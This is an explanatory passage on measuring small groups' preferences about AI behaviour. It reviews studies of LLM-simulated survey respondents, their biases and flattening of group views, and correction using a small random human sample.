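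### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether differences between raters carry over into a model's behaviour. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five AI responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings.

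This design is much better for estimating group averages than collecting hundreds of ratings from each person. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 5,475 ratings of toxicity are equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones, while Homan and colleagues' 101,286 are equivalent to about 840. However, each response had only about three raters, too few to show how a group reacted to it.

Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated them over a quarter higher than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression and are probably changes in odds, not in average scores. As in the safety study, the regression pools individual participants but not demographic groups. People within a group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for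 perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group compared.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Average difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points | 0.010 |
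| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points | 0.001 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −3.5 points | 0.002 |

The choice of raters changed the models' behaviour modestly, and the method of combining ratings mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, while training on the majority's verdict for each response reduced it by 15.8 points. This 8.4-point gap is more than twice as large as the one between women's and men's ratings.

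Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than White participants did, but training on their ratings produced models that scored lower on it. One possible reason is that people who rate generously also approve of responses that GPT-4o-mini scores poorly, so training on their ratings does less to discourage those responses. The scores therefore do not show that these models would serve Black users worse. Testing that would require Black participants to rate the retrained models.

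## Simulated respondents compared with group averages in human surveys

A language model will give an answer for any group a researcher can describe, including one with no raters or respondents. Researchers have checked such answers against large human surveys, mostly on American politics. One study used opinions on facial recognition, which is closer to AI behaviour but still a different subject.

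### Two ways to ask

One way is to describe a single person, called a persona, and have the model answer as that person:

> You are a 71-year-old woman living in the United States. You finished high school, are retired and consider yourself a political moderate. Should AI tools that anyone can use be allowed to give personalised legal advice? Reply with 1 for yes, 2 for no or 3 for don't know.

The researcher repeats this for many personas and averages the replies. If the mix of personas matches the poststratification frame, the procedure resembles MRP with the language model in place of the regression.

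The other way is to ask for the whole group's answers at once:

> Think of women over 65 living in the United States. What percentage of them would say that AI tools that anyone can use should be allowed to give personalised legal advice? Give percentages for yes, no and don't know that add up to 100.

Both appeal to researchers who lack auxiliary data, as most who study AI behaviour do. In place of that data, they could use a simulated average as the prediction towards which partial pooling pulls a group's own answers.

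How much weight a prediction from simulated respondents deserves depends on its typical error. By the pooling formula given earlier, if opinion in the group is evenly split, a prediction that is typically off by 5 points deserves as much weight as 100 respondents from the group, and one that is typically off by 20 points deserves as much as about six.

### Origins in political polling

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced simulated survey participants, which they called silicon samples, in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 thousands of backstories taken from real survey participants, then had it describe members of each party and predict votes. In some settings, its answers resembled those of the matching human groups.

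*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The models' answers matched the views of older adults, Mormons and widowed people especially poorly, according to the summary in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026).

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) had GPT-3.5 write short letters to the editor as people of a given ideology, age, gender and race, each with a score for the person's position. They collected 56,000 responses on seven issues for about $18 and compared them with a large American survey. Differences between ideological groups matched the survey well, with correlations typically above 0.85. Differences by age, race and gender matched much less well, even though Sanders and colleagues had deliberately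 picked questions on which demographics mattered more than usual and ideology less.

The ideological result is also weaker than it sounds. There were only five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, so a model that correctly predicts which side supports a policy will get a high correlation even if its estimated levels of support are wrong.

### Asking for a group's distribution

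Some of the same researchers later compared the two ways of asking in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They tested GPT-4o mini on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race (White or non-White), which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they had the model answer 20 times as a random member of the group, and separately asked it for the group's distribution of answers.

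Asking the model for the distribution of answers gave a more accurate average than using personas in 73% of the combinations. The average error was about 10 points smaller on a scale from 0 to 100. Personas did worse partly because the model often chose the same option all 20 times, so a group that splits 60 to 40 could appear unanimous.

The better method still made large errors, averaging 14.7 points with a standard deviation of 14.0. This implies a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 20 points. For an evenly split yes/no question, surveying six randomly chosen members of a group would give about as good an estimate. If a survey already includes 30 members, pooling their answers with such a prediction would give those answers a weight of about 0.83, so the simulation would change the estimate little.

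Errors were about 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderate ones, and 1.3 points larger for very liberal groups. They hardly differed by gender or between White and non-White groups. But "non-White" combines most of the small ethnic groups that a researcher might want to study, so this comparison can't show how accurate the model is for any one of them.

Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the errors from the group and the question's wording, so that pollsters would know when to trust the model. For the distribution method, their best regressions explained about 27% of the variation in the error of the average on questions left out of the fitting. The regressions could not predict the persona method's errors at all.

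### Accurate national figures with inaccurate groups

GPT-4o mini is an old and cheap model. Shor and colleagues cover many more in an unfinished draft of January 2026 (18 according to the abstract, about 30 in the tables), including some released in late 2025. The models answered 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 edition of the same survey. For each model, this table gives the median error across the questions, in percentage points:

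| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash was among the most accurate models for the whole population but among the least accurate for the parties, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the national figure. A researcher who checked only that figure would choose the wrong model for estimating groups.

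Every model in the comparison had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on a persona's party and used other characteristics much less accurately. They also cite earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers got worse when the persona omitted party and ideology. This reliance on party is a bad sign for questions about AI behaviour, because probably very little published text describes what Republicans think about chatbots giving legal advice, whereas plenty describes what they think about abortion.

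Shor and colleagues say that accuracy falls substantially in rarer groups and give Black Republicans as an example. Their own figures, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, support this only in part:

| Group | Respondents | Mean error | Questions with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 points | 80% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |
| All Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 points | 90% |
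| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |

The model picked the majority side less often for Black Republicans than for Republicans as a whole, but its mean error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans. They may be more evenly divided on these questions, which would make the majority side harder to guess. Simulation was very inaccurate for this group, but the results don't show that the group's rarity was the reason.

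### Sensitivity to the prompt

Shor and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 200 personas 100 times, changing only the order in which the prompt listed their characteristics. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest estimate of support was at least 10 points above the lowest. For one question about abortion, the estimates ranged from 21% to 41%.

These are the extremes of 100 runs. Based on the standard deviations, two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points, and some of that is probably the model's ordinary randomness. The order of the characteristics therefore seems to matter less than the draft suggests, at least for the overall figure. Single subgroups could shift more, because shifts in different directions can partly cancel out in the overall figure.

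Other details of a prompt can matter. In early versions of their prompt, Sanders and colleagues found that the model sometimes reversed the scale, giving 1 to a position it had previously scored 5. They fixed this by stating what each end of the scale meant. When Gong and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that a distribution need not be symmetric or include every option, the error in the average rose by about 1 point.

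A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated answers doesn't account for any of this. With 10,000 replies it would be about 1 point, however much the prompt had shifted the answers. A researcher can measure the effect by trying several orders and wordings, but different prompts can produce similar estimates that are all wrong. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose quality checks for deciding early on whether simulation is viable, without first paying for a survey on the subject. Such checks could rule a model out, but confirming that its estimates for a group are close to the true values requires human answers.

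### Whether the persona adds anything

If a model gives the same answers with and without a persona, its answers can't reveal differences between groups. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using American answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, each answered 31 questions for each of more than 2,300 respondents. One version of the prompt described the respondent's sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, and the other contained only the question.

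| | Exact matches without a persona | Exact matches with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of answers. Without a persona, every respondent gets the same prompt, so the first column measures how well a model does with no information about the person. Adding eight facts about each respondent hardly improved on that, and neither model's change was statistically significant.

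Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas caused disproportionate distortions in underrepresented groups, but their results give little reason to think that personas either help or harm small groups in particular. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups, where scores vary more by chance, and they went in both directions. Among the 45 people with the least education, personas raised exact matches by 3 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Among 27 Buddhists, they raised matches by 1 point for Llama and lowered them by 3 for Qwen. Of roughly 180 comparisons within subgroups, about six were significant at the 10% level, fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance alone.

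Matching individuals is also different from matching a group's average. Suppose 60% of a group says yes. A model that predicts yes for everyone matches 60% of individuals but puts support at 100%. If it instead predicts yes for a random 60% of the group, it gets the average exactly right but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). We therefore can't tell from the World Values Survey test how far off the group averages were.

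Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. If 70% of people prefer one story, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular story agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 may therefore just be good at identifying the popular choice, which helps to estimate a national average but not the preferences of a group that differs from it.

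Choosing the right characteristics may make personas more useful. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing them, using six models and four surveys from the US and Germany. They note that one of the few consistent findings so far is that the choice matters and longer descriptions are not always better. In one study they review, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as a combination of demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. In another, irrelevant details such as a favourite colour lowered accuracy on factual tasks by up to 30 points.

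Fröhling and colleagues hypothesise that personas help most on questions where people's answers vary a lot. Predicting which side someone takes on such a question requires information about that person, so a persona would help only if its description includes whatever people disagree about. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is probably already the majority's, and a persona can only move it away.

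The problem persists in newer models. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporean respondents 30 times each with GPT-5.4, using 27 questions about immigration and ethics. They found that the simulated averages were moderately faithful to the human ones, but the answers varied too little and the associations between opinions did not match those among Singaporeans. They also cite an earlier Singapore study in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly reports better accuracy for educated, richer and politically moderate people.

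### The closest tests to AI behaviour

Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, simulated opinions about one use of AI, facial recognition. An earlier survey had asked people in China, Germany, the UK and the US to rate their acceptance of it in general, in public and in the private sphere, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept). In February 2025, Ma had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 answer the same three questions while playing the role of each of the survey's 6,076 respondents.

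Ma wrote three personas for each respondent. The first gave only demographics: age, gender, income, education, whether the person belonged to an ethnic minority, and whether they lived in a rural or urban area. The second gave only the person's experience and views of facial recognition, such as how often they used it, whether they thought it increased efficiency, where it could be useful and how reliable it was. The third combined the two. The table shows the range of results across the three models and three questions:

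| Persona | Average error for an individual | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.90 to 1.73 scale points | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Experience and views only | 0.75 to 1.12 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Given only demographics, the models were barely better than chance at identifying which respondents were more accepting.

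The models may have failed partly because they were apparently not told whether a person lived in, for example, China or Germany. The sample persona refers to "your country" without naming it, and country is not among the characteristics that Ma lists. If acceptance differs between the four countries, naming the country might have improved the results considerably.

The better results from the other two personas are of limited use for estimating small groups' preferences. Someone who considers facial recognition efficient, useful and reliable will probably accept it, and a regression fitted to the survey could use those views as predictors too. More importantly, the researcher has to survey people to learn these views, and could ask them directly about acceptance in the same survey. A group that wasn't surveyed has given no such answers, and censuses don't record how many of its members find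 facial recognition reliable, so in practice the researcher would be left with the demographics-only persona.

Ma's test measures agreement with individuals, and Ma does not report results by country or any other subgroup. The simulated group averages could therefore be closer to the human ones than the kappas would lead one to expect. Ma recommends the method for early stages of research, such as trying out survey questions, but says researchers should still validate the results with human answers.

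The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, large consultations in which people around the world give their views on AI. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a standard method for using these answers to measure how accurately language models represent the views of different demographic groups. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, presents the method as a way to check whether simulations represent the communities they are meant to model.

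This is the right comparison for questions about AI behaviour, but we can't learn how accurate any model is from the method alone. The other comparisons described here concern politics, general values, life choices or facial recognition, so applying their results to what people want from a chatbot is a guess.

Small segments would also limit what the CIP framework can show. With 30 people in a segment, the human average is so noisy that even a perfect simulation would often appear to be 10 points off. Testing simulation on small groups therefore requires many more human respondents than there are in the surveys it is meant to supplement.

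### Published results in the training data

A model can match a survey without being able to predict opinion if its training data included the results. Language models learn largely from web text, which includes poll reports and sometimes the survey data themselves. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The 2022 survey they used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023. They think the training data are unlikely to include the exact figures for their 20 groups, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the data contain.

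Shor and colleagues chose the 2021 survey because they were reasonably certain that every model's training data extended that far. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but also means that all of them could have been trained on reports of the results. The World Values Survey answers from Singapore date from 2022 or earlier, long before GPT-5.4.

Questions about events after a model's training data ends avoid the problem. GPT-3.5's data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When Sanders and colleagues asked it about American involvement in the war, its answers followed the usual ideological divide, which didn't fit this issue. Its answers were much better on issues such as abortion, which people had written about for decades.

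Verasight has found a similar pattern, though it sells surveys of human panels and so has a commercial interest in simulated respondents doing badly. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of around 4 points for Donald Trump's approval rating but poor predictions for questions that pollsters ask less often. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated answers about brands and products were much worse than those about politics. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that even Verasight's best simulation method failed when results were broken down by subgroup. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval but very few on how blunt a chatbot's advice should be, so accurate predictions of his approval are weak evidence that simulated respondents can predict opinions about chatbot bluntness.

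A model whose training data included last year's poll results can help estimate this year's opinion if views have changed little. But testing the model on those results overstates how accurate it will be for new questions and for groups with no published results.

Small groups are the most likely to be missing from survey tables. YouGov's table on AI legal advice omits percentages for Black Americans, so a model trained on it could reproduce the figures for men and women exactly and still have no figures for Black Americans to learn from.

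## Variation within groups and the portrayal of groups by simulated respondents

A group's average doesn't show how much its members disagree, or which views they tend to hold together. Suppose six people from one group rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a language model then answers as each of them. One statement is that chatbots should refuse fewer requests, the other that they should give fewer warnings:

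| Person | Real: refuse less | Real: warn less | Simulated: refuse less | Simulated: warn less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every column averages 3, but the real answers are more than twice as spread out as the simulated ones. The correlation between answers to the two statements is 0 for the real people and 1 for the simulated respondents. A company that saw only the simulated answers might offer one permissive setting with fewer refusals and warnings, although none of the six real people agreed with both statements.

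Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed early on that simulated respondents have both problems. They built personas from 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer as each person and rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and Republicans. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test, but the simulated answers varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups.

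If simulated answers vary too little, a researcher who uses them to plan a survey can recruit too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many respondents a survey would need to be almost certain of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 33 using simulated answers and about 300 using real ones.

They also ran regressions to see how the ratings depended on age, race, party and other traits. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of the coefficients, a researcher would have got the direction of a relationship wrong.

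### How much a persona captures about a person

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but newer ones also miss most of what distinguishes one person from another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

Ahn and colleagues separated noise from stable opinion using a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answers. General tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything, made up 6.4%. The remaining 38.8% was noise, meaning whatever changed when the same person answered the same question again.

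No method can predict the noise, so any persona could explain at most 61.2% of the variation. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3%, even though its personas drew on each person's answers to many other questions. It recovered about a tenth of people's stable reactions to particular questions, whereas their earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this. By the dataset creators' measure, the model was 89% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone, with no variation between respondents, scored 93%.

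Training a model on human answers can make the variation in its answers look right without making it more informative. In another dataset, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised the spread of its answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the model then captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as it had before, which means that much of the added variation was assigned to the wrong people. The typical error in its averages also rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

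None of the questions concerned AI behaviour specifically. The model recovered about a quarter of people's stable reactions on ten questions about which policies they supported, but only about 1% on 29 other questions. Questions about what chatbots should be allowed to do may be closer to the policy questions than to the others, but this may not be true of questions about how a chatbot should talk.

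Simulated group averages could be right despite these low figures. In YouGov's poll, the gap between men and women accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in answers about AI legal advice, so a simulation that matched both averages exactly but used no other information about respondents would explain no more than that. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study of averages doesn't need to reproduce individuals' answers.

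### Groups that are too far apart and too uniform

For subgroup estimates, it matters more whether the variation falls between groups or within them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built a persona for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and asked two models 15 questions about attitudes. The personas included each person's country and personal values. This table splits the variance of the answers, with the total human variance set to 1. The last two columns for the models are approximate, because they combine two of the reported figures:

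| | Predictable from the persona | Not predictable from the persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's responses have close to the same total variation as human responses, but too much of it is between personas. Measured in standard deviations, the differences between its personas are about 1.8 times as large as those between real people with the corresponding profiles, while responses within a profile vary far too little. A researcher who checked only the total would miss both errors. Asking the same persona repeatedly doesn't fix this, because it adds only 12% of the variation found among real people who share a profile.

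Removing characteristics from the persona doesn't stop a model from relying too heavily on those that remain. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential characteristic for a question, the next most influential one took its place in 13 of 15 cases. A model given only age, sex and education might therefore give them too much weight, which is a problem if they have little to do with what people want from AI.

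Simulated respondents do not always exaggerate group differences. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models a workplace questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had filled in. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real gap of 0.46. For education, the simulated shift was smaller than the real gap (0.33 against 0.44).

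The European results are also somewhat encouraging for people who only want averages. A simulated answer correlated more strongly with the estimated average for its profile (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than one real person's answer did (0.44). Averaging two real people's answers for that profile would do about as well as the simulation. Adding more real people would keep improving the estimate, but adding more simulated ones would hardly help. Suchecki and Florès also found that each model shifted its answers up or down by its own amount, which these correlations don't reflect.

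### Opinions that fit together too well

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected, and that mainly the politically engaged hold tightly connected ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses his work to interpret a common fault of simulated respondents, which is that each respondent's opinions are too consistent with one another.

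In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) tested 28 models for this fault, using 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One of their measures is the share of all variation that a single underlying scale could explain. For two questions with a positive correlation of *r*, that share is (1 + *r*)/2, so in the invented table above it is 50% for the real people and 100% for the simulated ones.

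Across the models, simulated opinions were much more closely connected to each other than human opinions were. Accounting for the traits listed in the personas weakened these connections far more for the models than for humans, which suggests that the models derive many opinions from the same few traits. Real people's opinions are also connected for reasons that aren't listed in any persona.

Claude Opus 5, a very recent model, exaggerates correlations between survey variables less than three open models do, but still exaggerates them. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares correlations for 171 pairs of variables. The median absolute correlation was 0.13 among real respondents, 0.48 for Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 for the open models. The models' correlations may be too strong because a model answering several questions in one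 reply bases each answer partly on the earlier ones, which keeps the answers consistent.

Such connections can produce false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude supposedly influences another through a third. None was detectable in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated answers. The best of the 37 language models reproduced the questionnaire's overall statistical properties no better than a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers.

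Fine-tuning may improve the answers to single questions without improving the connections between them. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared persona prompts with versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the human distribution of answers for eight of the ten groups. But their answers often varied more than the human ones, while answers from persona prompts varied too little.

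Williams and colleagues then checked whether groups that score high on one question also score high on the right other questions. They correlated the simulated pattern with the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.09 |
| Human averages, randomly shuffled | 0.00 |
| One half of the human respondents against the other half | 0.999 |

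Both methods did badly, but the model was small (Phi-3-mini), so larger ones might do better. The test is unusually relevant to subgroup estimation because it uses group averages instead of individuals. A researcher who knows that a group wants fewer refusals would learn little from the simulation about what else that group wants.

### Where personas do well

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used LISS, a Dutch panel that surveys the same randomly recruited households year after year. The researchers built personas from people's backgrounds and their answers before 2023, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the same people's later answers, with 500 people for each task.

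On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 without a persona matched the person's answer 48% of the time. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 51%, and the best combination of model and earlier answers reached 54%. The distribution of answers improved more. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.53 without a persona to 0.38 with background facts and 0.31 with relevant earlier answers. Part of this gain probably comes simply from varying the prompt, since a model given the same prompt 500 times tends to repeat itself.

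The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest from them for social integration and for leisure and personality, which depend more on personal experience. Preferences about chatbots could resemble either set of topics, since whether a chatbot should give legal advice is similar to a political question, while whether it should be warm or blunt seems closer to personality.

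Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups and household types, but it was much lower for people with uncommon patterns of answers than for people with common ones. The models were most accurate when most people gave the same answer. Jia and colleagues also grouped the real and simulated respondents into clusters with similar answers, and the two sets of clusters agreed hardly better than chance in nearly every setting. Similar accuracy across demographic groups can therefore hide the loss of minority views within each group.

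### Groups as outsiders see them

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that the way developers train language models causes these failures, and it separates two problems. The first is misportrayal. Text on the web rarely states its author's identity, and text that mentions, say, blind people may well come from someone who can see. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore reproduce what others think of blind people. The second is flattening. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours the typical view in a group over less common ones.

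Wang and colleagues put questions to 3,200 people in 16 demographic groups and to four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Six measures were used to check whether the models' answers were closer to the imitations or to the group's own answers. For questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The comparisons overlap because all six measures use the same answers.

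In one reply about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision who could not fully see the crowds at the border. Real people with impaired vision have opinions about immigration unrelated to their eyesight. *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit of 1,512 personas written by three models, similarly reports that the models emphasized race more than human writers did and used too much culturally coded language.

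When the question was whether a message was toxic, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Simulated raters of AI responses may therefore be less prone to this problem than simulated respondents to open questions. One of the nine questions was about using chatbots in therapy, but the comparison with outsiders did not include it.

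Flattening also occurs outside demographics and politics. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares simulated shoppers with real Amazon customers. Simulated shoppers in the same group had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical tastes, while matched real customers averaged 0.56 to 0.68. Accuracy on individual products looked good and did not reveal the flattening.

Two changes reduced these problems, but neither fully solved them. Giving the persona a name common in the group, instead of stating the group, often brought answers closer to those of Black men and women. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, made the answers more varied.

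Flattening does no harm to an estimate of a group's average if the typical view that remains is also the average one. A company choosing a single default for all users could then use the simulated average, within the limits on accuracy described in the previous section. But the company would not learn from a flattened simulation that some people in a group want blunt advice and others want gentle advice, so it would see no reason to offer a choice.

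### Asking a chatbot what people want from chatbots

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, add warnings and take a certain tone, and this training may affect the answers chatbots give when they simulate respondents to surveys about AI. For example, a model that has learned to send people with legal questions to a lawyer may give the same advice when it answers as a 71-year-old woman, regardless of what women of that age think. Its developer would then mistake its own policy for public opinion. Surveys about abortion or immigration don't raise this problem.

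Nobody appears to have tested this concern directly, but some related results make it plausible. Training could partly explain the shift that Suchecki and Florès found in each model's answers. Williams and colleagues also cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models agreed more with the demographic groups that had supplied their annotators. However, models can express opinions that differ from their defaults when a persona calls for it, and their training data probably include many complaints about chatbots that refuse too much.

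The damage would depend on whether training shifts all personas' answers by the same amount. If training lowered simulated support for AI legal advice by ten points among both men and women, the levels would be wrong but the gap between men and women would remain. If training made the model ignore the persona, simulated men and women would give the same answer and the gap would disappear.

A fairly simple test would be to give the same personas and questions to a model before and after its developer trained it to behave in a particular way, and compare both sets of answers with a human survey. If the training moved the simulated answers away from the human ones, the concern would be justified. Outsiders could do this with open models whose developers release both versions.

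The error could also build up. Suppose a company revises its rules to fit simulated answers, trains its next model on the revised rules, and then simulates the public again with that model. Each round would make the rules look more popular, even if no real person's opinion had changed.

### Whether a simulation can count as consultation

OpenAI asked people for input on its Model Spec. If it had simulated them instead, it might have learned something about public opinion, but it probably could not have claimed to have consulted anyone. Pew Research Center has experimented with simulated respondents but does not publish results from them. It argues that the point of polling is to ask real people, even if AI gets better at imitating their answers.

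Wang and colleagues object that simulation continues a long practice of speaking for others. They give the example of autism, where caretakers and relatives have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. A real respondent can also reject a question or raise something the researcher had not considered, as PRISM's participants did when they wrote instructions for an AI in their own words. A simulated respondent can produce objections too, but they do not come from members of the group.

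One argument for simulation is that MRP also assigns opinions to people nobody asked, including whole groups with no respondents, and few people object to that. Simulation might also lead a company to consider a group it would otherwise have ignored. Even Wang and colleagues accept that simulated answers may be appropriate for pilot studies, when a study with people would cost too much, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

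The comparison with MRP supports using simulation to estimate opinion, but not to consult people. A company can do either without the other. If it listens to ten members of a group at a public meeting, it has consulted them, even though they may be a poor sample of the group. With a perfectly accurate simulation, it would learn what the group prefers without giving any member a say. The company can reasonably use simulated answers as a forecast of the group's real ones, provided that it calls them a forecast and lets the group's members dispute them.

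## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who surveys even a few of the people a language model is meant to represent can measure the error in the model's answers and correct for it. Statisticians call this rectification, or prediction-powered inference, the name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023.

The researcher simulates answers for a large number of people who match the group, for example by drawing personas from a poststratification frame. They also survey a small random sample of real people from the group and simulate each of those people too. Then:

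rectified estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human − simulated) over the people surveyed

Suppose that 50% of 10,000 simulated women over 65 would allow AI legal advice. Of 30 real women over 65, 11 say yes (37%), while 14 of their simulated versions do (47%). The real women's rate is 10 points lower, so we subtract 10 points from 50% and estimate 40%. This is slightly higher than the real women's 37% because their simulated versions were less favourable than simulated women over 65 in general, which suggests the sample included slightly too many women who would say no.

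Rectification removes the model's bias whatever its cause. Let *H* be the group's true average and *M* the average the model would give if it simulated every member. Over many random samples, the human answers average *H* and the simulated answers for the same people average *M*, so the rectified estimate averages *M* + (*H* − *M*) = *H*. Rectification would also remove the bias that arises if a chatbot's training affects its predictions of what other people want from chatbots.

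The human sample has to be random. Any selection bias in it carries over to the rectified estimate, however many answers the researcher simulates.

### Why the human sample has to come from the group

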